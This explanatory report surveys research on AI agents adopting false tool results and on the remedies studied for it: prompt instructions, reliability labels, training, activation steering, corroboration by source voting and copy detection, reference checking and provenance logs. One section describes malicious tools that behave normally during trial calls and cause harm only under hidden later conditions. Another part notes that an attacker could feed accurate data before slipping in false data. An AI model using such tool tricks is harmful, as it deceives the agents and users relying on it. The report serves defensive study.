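q > c / (c + g)

A remedy that stops agents from adopting 5 of every 100 false results, but spoils their answers on 3 of every 100 true ones, does more good than harm only if more than 37.5% of results are false. Few databases are that inaccurate. This calculation also favours the remedy, because an agent that rejects a false value may still not find the true one.

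### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested three additions to the prompt on six models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. "Compare" told the agent to weigh a tool's result against its prior knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to make one substantively different check whenever a result conflicted with what it knew, and not to "simply repeat the original query". "Disclose" told it to give the user the competing claims and explain why it chose one over the other.

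Each cell gives the average accuracy with correct results, then the average adoption rate with false ones, both in percent:

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

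Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the verify instruction because it made agents less likely to adopt false results from each of the three tools, with almost no downside. Agents that received it still repeated 70% of the false search results.

The compare instruction lowered average accuracy in search by 3.3 points, almost entirely because of one model. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a point. When search results were false, Qwen3-30B received the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions with this instruction, compared with 381 with the verify instruction. It probably answered many questions from memory without searching, which would also explain its lower accuracy. With the sub-agent, the loss of accuracy was spread over more models.

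The averages also make the compare instruction look more effective in search than it was. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but much of that drop came from counting a different set of questions. With the instruction, the false answer reached the model on 85 additional questions, and it adopted only 13 of those answers. On the questions that counted in both conditions, its adoption rate fell by 3.1 points. Across the six models, the average reduction on matched questions was 5.3 points for compare and 4.0 for verify. By the formula above, the compare instruction is worth using in search only if at least about 38% of results are false. The verify instruction is worth using at almost any error rate, because the harm measured from it was 0.1 points and could easily be zero.

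But the instruction's benefit varied a lot between models and tools. In search, it lowered adoption by 11.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by less than a point for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised adoption by 2.8 points for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, adoption fell most for GPT-5.4 nano, by 29.1 points. A developer who tests an instruction with one tool learns little about how it will work with another.

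The disclose instruction barely changed adoption, but adoption is a poor measure of the instruction's effect, because an agent that repeated a false value with a clear warning to the user would still count as having adopted it.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* tested a more general warning that tool feedback may be unreliable. At corruption rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, the warning raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score on Wikipedia questions by 4.9, 2.9 and 5.7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 3.2, 4.6 and 1.4. These gains are small compared with the about 40 points Qwen2.5-7B lost when every result was misleading. The study gives no comparable figure for how much the warning lowers F1 when all the results are sound.

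### Verification needs an independent source

Telling an agent to verify a result helps little if the agent has no other source to check. In these experiments, a second search only seemed to confirm the first, and the sub-agent returned the same stored summary every time the agent queried it.

With the instruction to verify, adoption of the sub-agent's false claims fell from 33.0% to 23.5% for famous nineteenth-century novels, which the models had probably read about in training. For papers published after the models' training, adoption was 58.2% without the instruction and 58.3% with it. The agents had no second source or knowledge of their own to check those papers' summaries against.

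Arithmetic is different because a model can work out the answer itself. The verify instruction cut adoption from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms, which are harder to do without the tool. Writing a different program for the same problem would have helped little, because the executor distorted every number by the same factor. An agent could have exposed the fault by running a sum with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, which would also have come back wrong. Similarly, an agent can test a database by querying a value it already knows. This can reveal a fault that affects the whole table, but not one confined to a single row.

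#### Asking the same tool twice

*Don't Blindly Trust It* also tested a filter that runs outside the model. For each query, the software fetched two results independently and compared their words. If A and B are the two sets of words, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The agent received a result only if J was at least 0.5. Otherwise it received a message that there were no results.

In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the filter let no corrupted results through. But as the corruption rate rose from 30% to 50% to 70%, the share of results it accepted fell from 51% to 23% to 8%. These shares are close to (1 − r)², the chance that two independent results are both genuine when the corruption rate is r. The filter was therefore also discarding genuine results whenever the other result in the pair was corrupted.

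The filter's perfect record also depended on corrupted results differing from each other. A false row in a database is the same both times, so J is 1 and the filter accepts it.

The filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.7 to 4.8. A likely reason is that an agent has to answer from memory once the filter removes its evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B does this better. With no evidence, it scored 22.3 and Llama scored 2.9. This explanation also fits Qwen2.5-7B's results at a corruption rate of 70%, where the filter raised the model's success rate by 27.4 points on questions it could answer from memory and lowered it by 1.3 points on the rest. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because it didn't consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

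### Reliability labels

A label gives the agent a reason for doubt that the data itself lacks. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and instructed the same six models to consider them. The average adoption rates were:

| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
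| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |

All six models adopted false results less often when the label was "Low" than when it was "High". The source name hardly mattered, and models adopted false results labelled Reuters at almost the same rate as those labelled Reddit. This fits what Ashkinaze and colleagues found when they gave models a claim from one news site and nothing to compare it with.

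The labelled runs also included an instruction to think about reliability, so comparing them with unlabelled runs doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of false results without labels and 67% to 75% with them, even when the label was "High". With the labels but without the instruction, it adopted 78% to 83%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the instruction rather than from what the labels said.

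Without the instruction, no label had a statistically significant average effect, and the rates were 73.8% for "Low" and 74.6% for "High". This is a practical problem because the company that supplies the data can attach a label but usually doesn't write the agent's prompt. The experiment labeled only false results, so it can't show how often a mistaken "Low" would make an agent discard a correct value.

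#### Training models to use labels

If models give little weight to labels, developers could train them to give more. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed this and called it credibility-aware generation. The paper found that models of the time made poor use of labels. On one set of questions that required several documents, adding labels lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 17.6%.

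To make training data, the team took existing questions with retrieved passages and marked each passage as high, medium or low in credibility, based at this stage only on its relevance to the question. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the marked passages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to both the content and the credibility of the passages. The team trained models to produce these explanations.

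After training, Llama 2 7B scored 57.8% on the same questions. A version trained on similar data without labels scored 24.5%, but it also lacked the explanations, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The training also helped with fake news, although its labels had covered only relevance. When three in four articles were fake, Mistral 7B answered 20.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly without labels, 31.5% with labels, and 61.3% with labels and training.

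Simple labels seem to work at least as well as precise ones. Pan and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 9 usually gave worse results than three levels. In the later search experiment, the label "Low" reduced adoption slightly more than 0.10 did.

#### Who writes the label?

The labels in the fake-news test were always right because the researchers had commissioned the fakes themselves. Labels from an automatic system are less accurate. When Pan and colleagues replaced a retrieval program's labels with perfect ones, the trained 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three question sets rose from 46.6% to 61.0%. However, the perfect labels marked exactly the passages needed for the answer, so they also gave part of it away. A deliberately false label could presumably steer a model towards the wrong passage, but the team didn't test such labels.

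Labels can help an agent spot false rows if the people who supply those rows don't control the labels. Suppose 5% of a table's rows are false, and an independent reviewer marks 80% of the false rows and 10% of the true rows as "Low". A row marked "Low" then has about a 30% chance of being false, and one marked "High" has about a 1.2% chance. If whoever supplies a false row always labels it "High", and the true rows are labelled as before, the chance that a "High" row is false rises to 5.5%, slightly above the 5% for a row with no label. An agent that had learned to trust "High" would also be easier to fool than one that ignored labels.

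The label therefore has to come from someone other than the data's supplier, in a field the supplier can't edit. Whoever assigns the label also has to know something relevant about the data. An honest reviewer who knew only that the Monowi figure came from the Census Bureau would probably mark it "High", but might not after reading the Bureau's documentation on noise.

### Training models to resist false results

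Yang and colleagues also tried to train resistance directly, without labels. They applied four methods to three models, using questions that were separate from the test:

- Two methods had the models imitate successful runs. One used only runs with correct search results, and the other added runs in which an agent had resisted a false result.
- Preference training showed a model two responses to the same false result and trained it to favour the one that resisted.
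- Reward training had a model answer each question several times and reinforced the correct answers.

This table gives the change in adoption of false results, followed by the change in accuracy with correct ones, in points:

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation, with resistance added | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
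| Preference training | −4.7 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reward training | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models. Its best result was for Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell by 4.7 points and accuracy by 1.7. That tradeoff would be worthwhile if about 27% of results were false. The largest reduction in adoption in the table, 6.1 points, came with an even larger drop in accuracy.

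A fifth method did worse. It trained Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's word probabilities on a mixture of correct and false results. The model's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and it adopted false results slightly more often.

The small scale of the training may explain some of this. The imitation methods used at most 258 runs, and preference training used 327 pairs. All of these examples came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models were learning from another model's way of working. Reward training was limited in a different way, because it learns from differences between a model's answers to the same question, and here each model gave only four. If a model adopts a false value 80% of the time, all four answers will contain it in about 41% of cases, leaving no better answer to reinforce. These experiments show that a small amount of standard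 training isn't a reliable fix, but they provide little evidence about what a large developer could achieve by including false tool results throughout a model's training.

#### Removing the effect of repetition

Training worked much better on a narrower problem. Schuster and colleagues found that models stop preferring a more credible source when a less credible source's table appears twice. They first tried a prompt that told models to assess the sources and warned that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The prompt weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the preference for the more credible source.

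They then trained Gemma 3 4B to respond to a repeated table as if it had appeared once. A frozen copy of the original model served as the teacher. Let U be a prompt that shows each table once, and R the same prompt with one table repeated. T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two possible answers. Training minimised

L = 0.2 · D(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + 0.8 · D(T(U) ‖ S(R))

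D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The S(U) term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The S(R) term pushes the student to give the same answers when a table is repeated.

Training combined with a prompt to consider credibility greatly reduced the effect of repetition. When a government table faced one with no source, the effect fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of the original preference. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The training examples had used only newspapers and named people, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

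This task is easier than resisting false data because nobody has to know which table is true, so a program can produce any number of examples by copying a table. Because the training doesn't depend on which table is true, the student also inherits the teacher's preferences, justified or not, and would presumably still favour the Census Bureau over Elsie Eiler. The team tested the method only on one small model that chose between two answers, and they don't know whether it works in more realistic settings.

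### Steering a model with its own internal signals

A model's internal activity can differ between false and correct results even when the model accepts both. Yang and colleagues trained probes on three models' activity just after the code executor returned its first result, using only runs in which the model went on to accept that result. The probes separated correct from false results almost perfectly, scoring from 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance.

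The false results included numbers with the wrong sign or a large error, and a model can often estimate the answer to a sum well enough to notice such mistakes. If it retrieves a population figure for an unfamiliar village, it has nothing to compare the number with, so its activity might contain no signal that the figure is wrong.

The researchers then tried to make the models act on this difference. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activity between false and correct results and added a multiple of it while the model worked. The idea was to push the model towards the state it is usually in after a false result. They tested several strengths on 100 new problems:

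| Model and strength | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
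| GPT-OSS-20B, 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

Weak steering helped Qwen3-30B with no measured downside, but strong steering left it barely able to answer. Strong steering cut GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 15 points but raised the share of runs with no usable answer by 18, so it mostly replaced false answers with none. Gemma 4 31B did better when the researchers steered it the opposite way. At a strength of −0.5, its accuracy with false results rose from 17% to 36%, although its adoption rate hardly changed. The steering direction evidently doesn't simply make a model more or less suspicious.

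### Checking the action instead of the data

Another approach is to let the agent read whatever the tool returns and check what it is about to do. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied malicious tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when a later call meets hidden conditions. Their benchmark has 1,970 episodes and includes safe counterparts that closely resemble the malicious ones.

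Their defence, VISTA-Guard, makes three trial calls and counts signs of trouble, such as warnings, inconsistent results and changed identifiers. It combines these counts with a summary of the action the agent proposes. A language model trained on labelled episodes then decides whether to allow the action. As with the other remedies, two error rates matter:

| Method | Malicious actions accepted | Normal actions rejected |
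|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Simple word-based classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |

The GPT-5.4 judge blocked most malicious actions, but it also blocked four in five normal ones, which would make an agent nearly useless. A far simpler classifier trained on VISTA-Guard's summaries did better on both measures, so a suitable summary and relevant training seem to matter more here than a powerful model. The summary needed to include both the proposed action and the tool's earlier behaviour. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B rejected 89.0% of normal actions when it saw only the proposed action, compared with 18.8% when it saw both.

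The defence was less accurate with unfamiliar tools, where it accepted 2.4% of malicious actions and rejected 25.5% of normal ones. It also depends on the trial calls revealing signs of a problem, such as warnings or changed identifiers. Yan and colleagues designed it to judge whether an action is dangerous, not whether data is true. If a working database contained a false population figure, the trial calls would reveal no such signs, and reading one row would look safe.

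## Can a system find unreliable data by comparing sources?

If a working database contains a false population figure, checking the tool that returned it will not reveal the error, but another source may give a different number. Corroboration means comparing a claim with sources that reached their answers independently. It provides evidence about whether a value is true, which cannot be settled by identifying who issued the value or checking it for tampering.

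Suppose two sources each give a wrong population 10% of the time, and each error is equally likely to be any of 20 wrong figures. Both sources are right 81% of the time, and they give the same wrong figure 0.05% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 / 20). If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 1,600. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the chance rises to about 1 in 80. These figures assume that the sources err independently, which is often not true in practice.

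### Rating sources by how often they agree

Hwang and colleagues built a system, reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG), that rates sources by comparing them with each other, so nobody has to check facts by hand. It divides a database by source and has a language model answer each question once per source, reading only that source's documents. The model answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The software then groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018", and holds a weighted vote. The score of an answer u is

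score(u) = sum of vᵢ over every source i that gave the answer u

The weights vᵢ come from an earlier round of test questions, 200 in the main experiments. At first every source has the same weight. The software finds the winning answer to each test question and rates each source:

wᵢ = questions on which source i gave the winning answer / questions that source i answered

vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1

N is the number of sources. The new weights can change which answers win, which changes the ratings, so the software repeats both steps until the weights settle.

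For example, suppose an atlas gives a village's population as 1 and two websites give it as 2. In the test round, the atlas gave the winning answer to 108 of the 120 questions it covered, and each website gave the winning answer to 60 of 120. Their ratings are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so their weights are 1.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The answer 2 would win a simple majority vote, but 1 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.0.

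The same thing happened when Hwang and colleagues asked when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Two sources, rated 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018, one rated 0.89 gave November 2017, and three had no answer. Under the formula, the correct answer, 2017, scores higher, at 4.34 to 1.48.

RA-RAG also has to stop the model from answering from memory, because such answers would make the rating describe the model instead of the source. When Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, read irrelevant documents, it still answered 26% of the questions in one set correctly and made up answers to another 23%. A filter that checks whether each answer follows from the documents cut both figures to between 4% and 5%.

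#### Results and costs

For the main tests, the team used GPT-4o-mini to write true and false documents and distributed them among artificial sources. In the harshest test, each of nine sources was either honest (right 90% of the time) or adversarial (right 10% of the time). These are Llama 3 8B's percentages of correct answers on one question set:

| Adversarial sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
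|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 of 9 | 50.3 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The estimated ratings worked almost as well as the true ones. With a single adversary, the estimated ratings made no real difference because the others already outvoted it when all votes counted equally.

Querying every source separately takes many model calls, so RA-RAG works down its list from the most reliable source and stops once four have returned an answer. This took an average of 6.8 model calls per question with 10 sources and 8.7 with 1,000. Accuracy with 1,000 sources was 76.8%, compared with 78.0% when all of them were queried. Ordinary RAG needs one call and took 0.32 seconds per question on the team's hardware, compared with 1.65 seconds for RA-RAG with 10 sources. Rating the sources beforehand took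 about 9 minutes for 10 sources and 15 hours for 1,000.

Hwang and colleagues also rated two politicians and an account on X by turning their statements into yes-or-no questions and searching Google News. The estimated shares of true statements were close to those found by fact-checkers or the team: 17.5% against 16.5% for one politician, 53.9% against 60.6% for the other, and 66.0% against 73.8% for the account. Judging individual statements was harder. The system was right about 79.5% of the account's posts, compared with 73.8% if it had called every post true. They attribute the difficulty to a lack of other sources on breaking news.

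### When sources share their errors

RA-RAG could find the true answers with seven adversaries out of nine sources because the adversaries didn't coordinate. Each false source picked one of nine wrong answers at random. On a question that all nine sources cover, the true answer gets an average of 2.5 votes, while each wrong answer gets about 0.7 of the remaining 6.5. If the seven adversaries all gave the same wrong answer, it would get about 6.3 votes and usually win. The adversaries would then get ratings near 0.9 and the honest sources ratings near zero, so weighting votes by rating would give worse results than counting them equally.

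Copying causes the same failure, even when nobody intends to mislead. If three sources answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If source C copies source B, the majority answer is always B's, and accuracy drops back to 80%. If B is right only 60% of the time, so is the majority, even though source A is still right 80% of the time. In that case, RA-RAG would give B and C perfect ratings because they always match the majority, and would rate A at 0.56, the share of questions on which A agrees with B. Models also tend to favor repeated claims, but this error comes from the voting itself.

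RA-RAG has no step for detecting copies, and its artificial sources were designed to be independent. Database researchers had already studied the problem under the name truth discovery. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) set out the main idea that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Two good reference works will agree on most facts without copying, but they are unlikely to contain the same misprint.

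Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate this with five sources on where five computer scientists worked. Only source 1 is right throughout, and sources 4 and 5 copied source 3:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
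| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Without the two copiers, it would give the right answer for everyone except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources would tie.

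#### How to detect a copier

Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracies of two sources, n the number of possible false values, and c the share of its values that a copier copies. The probability that both give the same false value is

- (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n if they are independent, and
- c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n if source 2 copies source 1.

If both accuracies are 0.8, n is 10 and c is 0.8, the probability of a shared error is 0.004 if the sources are independent and 0.161 if one copies the other. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, so about 20 shared true values are as strong evidence of copying as one shared error. A disagreement divides the odds by five.

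Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that sources 1 and 2 in the table, which share three true values and no false ones, are independent. For sources 3 and 4, which share three errors, they calculate a chance of less than 0.1%.

The software then discounts the copied votes. If source 4 is certain to have copied source 3, and c is 0.8, source 4 counts as 0.2 of a vote. Source 5 counts as 0.04, because it could have copied from either of the others. Sources 3, 4 and 5 together have 1.24 votes, which is no longer enough to beat sources 1 and 2 on Dewitt and Halevy. BEA would still win for Carey, by 1.24 to 1, unless the software also accounts for source 1's higher accuracy.

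As in RA-RAG, the sources' accuracies and the true values are unknown at the start, so the algorithm repeatedly estimates copying, values and accuracies in turn. It has to allow for copying from the first round, because otherwise it could accept the errors of a widely copied source as true.

Dong and colleagues compared author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Choosing the most common list was right for 71% of those 100 books. Weighting each bookstore's vote by its accuracy gave 79%, allowing for copying between bookstores gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. Also treating similar lists as partial agreement raised this to 89%. The running time grew from 0.2 seconds to more than three minutes, but a company would need to run the comparison only occasionally.

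A vote among the ten bookstores that other stores copied most was right for only 58% of the books, so an agent that took frequent copying as a sign of quality would have done worse than one that counted every store equally.

#### Copies of a good source

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection works poorly when the original source is accurate, because the copies then share few errors. Methods that look only for direct copying can also miss cases where several sources copied the same one, or where a source copied another copy.

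The Monowi case combines these problems. City Population republishes the Census Bureau's count of two residents, and other sites might too. An algorithm would find that these sources agree and are almost always right, so it would have little reason to suspect copying. It couldn't use the errors caused by deliberate noise in village counts as evidence of copying unless it already had better figures for those villages.

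Weighting sources by reliability wouldn't help either, because RA-RAG gives each source a single rating. The Census Bureau would get a high rating for its state totals, so its count for a village would outweigh a report from a newspaper that had interviewed the only resident. A separate rating for very small places would be more accurate, but the system would need independent counts of enough villages to estimate that rating.

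A rating can also become outdated. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source might suddenly publish false information, for instance after someone hacks an account, and RA-RAG wouldn't update the source's rating until its next round of test questions. An attacker could exploit this delay by supplying accurate data for months and then a single piece of false data for profit.

### Checking one triple against its reference

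A knowledge graph may hold only one value for a fact, so the graph has no other value to compare it with. If the value has a reference, software can check whether the cited page supports it. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) argues that such automated checks are necessary because people can't check large graphs by hand.

*ProVe* describes a tool that checks Wikidata triples against the pages they cite. The tool turns a triple into a sentence, splits the cited page into passages and picks the five most relevant. A language model then estimates whether each passage supports the sentence, refutes it or does neither, and a small classifier combines the estimates into a verdict on the page.

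ProVe correctly judged whether a reference supported its triple in 79.4% of about 400 pairs, and in 87.5% of pairs in a test where every supporting page stated the fact explicitly in ordinary prose. These figures are hard to interpret because most references do support their triples. The half of the data used to compare ProVe with older systems had 158 supporting references and 25 others, so a program that accepted every reference would be right 86% of the time. HybridFC, one of the older systems, had exactly that accuracy and the same F1 scores as such a program. On macro F1, which weights both kinds of reference equally, ProVe scored 57.4% and HybridFC 46.2%.

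ProVe was poor at recognising pages that contradict a triple. Its training examples of contradictions were mostly artificial sentences, whereas real contradictions tend to be small differences in a value. For example, Wikidata gave Robert Brunton's date of birth as 23 March 1796, and the cited page gave 10 February. ProVe also ignores qualifiers such as dates, so it might accept 6 as Monowi's population in 2020 because the cited page gives that figure for 1990. It would also accept 2, because it checks only whether the cited page supports a figure, not whether the figure is true.

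The method has since become a working service. *ProVe*, from King's Knowledge Graph Lab, can check popular and randomly chosen Wikidata items in the background and store the results for other programs to use. An agent could look up a stored verdict much faster than it could read the cited page.

ProVe can't check the quarter or so of Wikidata's statements that have no reference, or those whose references aren't online. In a trial of citation checking on Wikipedia, described on Wikimedia Phabricator, the software couldn't process 41 of 292 edits that added a reference. In 20 of those, the citation had no web address, often because it cited a book.

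#### Searching for other evidence

If a triple has no reference, software can search for a page that supports it. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) gave Llama 3 70B one passage at a time and asked whether the passage directly proved the triple, gave some indication of it, or did neither. They counted only direct proof as support. They tested the prompt on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones, using passages from research abstracts.

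Of the statements that the model accepted, 88% were true, but it accepted only 44% of all true statements. These figures imply that it accepted about 6% of the false statements, so its main error was rejecting true ones. In a graph where 5% of statements are false, 92% of the statements it rejected would be true, and human reviewers would spend most of their time on correct data.

One of their examples shows why finding a supporting page isn't enough. To check whether Václav Havel, the former Czech president, had received the Concordia Prize, the model used a list of awards on an astrology site's birth-chart page. That page is weak evidence at best, and if the site had copied its list from Wikidata, the model would have been checking Wikidata against itself.

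*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 13,530 facts from three knowledge-graph datasets. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and commercial models judged each fact from memory or with Google results. The search results helped only some of the time and took much more computation. A majority vote among several models didn't consistently beat the best single models. Shami and colleagues conclude that the models were not yet stable or reliable enough for real use, though their test didn't focus on the strongest models of late 2026.

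Agreement among models is also different from agreement among sources. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a graph built from a textbook. A triple was kept only if two different models judged it correct in the context of the book, which removed 1,843 of 8,000 triples. The second model can catch the first one's misreadings, but comparing triples with the textbook can't reveal errors in the textbook itself.

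### When there is no second source

A system can corroborate a record only if someone else observed the same fact, which is true of some entries in a company's ledger but not others. A bank statement can confirm that a $4,300 payment left the account, because the bank recorded it separately, but not that the accountant charged it to the right department, since that decision may exist only in the ledger.

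Medical records can appear to have several sources when they have one. A hospital's chart, its pharmacy system and a discharge letter might all list a penicillin allergy because a nurse entered it once, on admission. An agent that queried all three would find that they agree, but removing duplicates would leave it with a single unconfirmed entry. To check the allergy, somebody would have to ask the patient again, find an older record from another hospital or order a test. Tracing the entry back to the nurse's form would not show whether the nurse heard the patient correctly.

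Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in specialised topics, which have few references to compare. Their system can't rate a source that overlaps with no others, because the only source to answer a question automatically wins the vote. Software can avoid that mistake by requiring a minimum number of independent answers and reporting "uncorroborated" when there are fewer. Most private records would then get that label, whether they are right or wrong.

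## What can a data system record and prove about its answers?

Many private records have no second source to check them against. The system that holds such a record can still log how it produced an answer, and it can sometimes prove to an outsider that the answer follows from the stored data. These methods address a value's origin, integrity and completeness, but not its truth.

### Which rows produced a result?

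Zhang, Genkin and colleagues, in *vSQL* (2017), illustrate database queries with two small tables, one of names and one of departments. Side by side, they look like this:

| Employee number | Table of names | Table of departments |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Kate | Sales |
| 1906 | no entry | Sales |
| 1908 | Lisa | HR |
| 2003 | Alice | R&D |
| 2019 | John | no entry |
| 2022 | no entry | HR |
| 2117 | Leo | R&D |

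A query that joins the two tables on the employee number should return Kate in Sales, Lisa in HR, and Alice and Leo in R&D. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) summarises several ways that database researchers describe where each result came from. The why-provenance of "Lisa, HR" is the pair of input rows numbered 1908. Its where-provenance gives the exact cells, so "HR" comes from the department column of one of those rows. How-provenance also records what the query did with the rows.

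How-provenance can be written as algebra. Let a and a′ be Alice's rows in the two tables, and l and l′ be Leo's. If a query asks which departments have a named employee, the provenance of "R&D" is

a·a′ + l·l′

A product means the result needs both rows, and a sum means either term is enough. If someone deletes Alice's name, the first term disappears, but "R&D" remains in the result because of Leo. A system that stores these formulas can compute which existing results depend on a deleted row.

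This kind of tracking covers one database. To exchange longer histories, programs can use PROV, the standard that Groth and Moreau introduced. According to W3C's primer, PROV represents the entities, people and processes involved in producing a piece of data. The documentation of prov, a Python library for writing these records, lists relations such as `used` and `wasGeneratedBy`. In simplified notation, a record for the 2020 population of Monowi could look like this:

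```
used(add_noise, raw_count)
wasGeneratedBy(census_table, add_noise)
wasDerivedFrom(census_table, raw_count)
wasAssociatedWith(add_noise, census_bureau)
used(run_query, census_table)
wasGeneratedBy(query_result, run_query)
```

An agent could follow the links from `query_result` back through `census_table` to `add_noise`, the step that may have created the phantom resident. But someone has to record that step, and a record that started at `census_table` would look just as orderly.

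### What should a record of a tool call contain?

Wang and colleagues recommend that a record of a tool call include the tool the agent selected, the format it expects, the arguments, the output and whatever later used that output. The record should also show where each argument came from. An ordinary log might show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the user or the page. This gap also matters for databases, because a query that uses an account number copied from the wrong document will return genuine rows about the wrong account.

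Some links in such a record are more reliable than others. Software can directly log that a query returned a certain row, but a person or a model judges later whether the row supports a claim. The least reliable links are the agent's own statements, such as a citation it wrote.

More detailed logs don't show whether a row changed an answer. To find that out, someone has to run the agent again without the row or track its influence in some other way. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log each step rather than every token if they expect audits, and to spend the rest of their budget on the ability to replay runs and on consistent rules for judging whether evidence supports an answer.

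### Finding the evidence after the answer

When a language model reads the data itself, the database can't track which parts the model used. Lin and colleagues built a tool called BLIP that looks for the evidence after the model answers. One of their examples is a police records project in which journalists want the names of officers who used force. A model may extract a name from a 35-page file, but the journalists then have to find the passage that supports it, and the project has more than 3,500 cases.

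Let T be the full text, Q the question and L(T, Q) the model's answer. BLIP looks for a part P of the text such that

L(P, Q) means the same as L(T, Q)

and removing any one sentence from P changes the answer. It splits the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance and normally adds them one at a time until the model gives the original answer again. It then deletes sentences, in growing batches if there are many, as long as the answer stays the same.

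Across five collections of documents, the recommended version reduced the text to 3% to 11% of its original length. Finding the evidence cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question, so doing both cost more than twice as much as answering alone.

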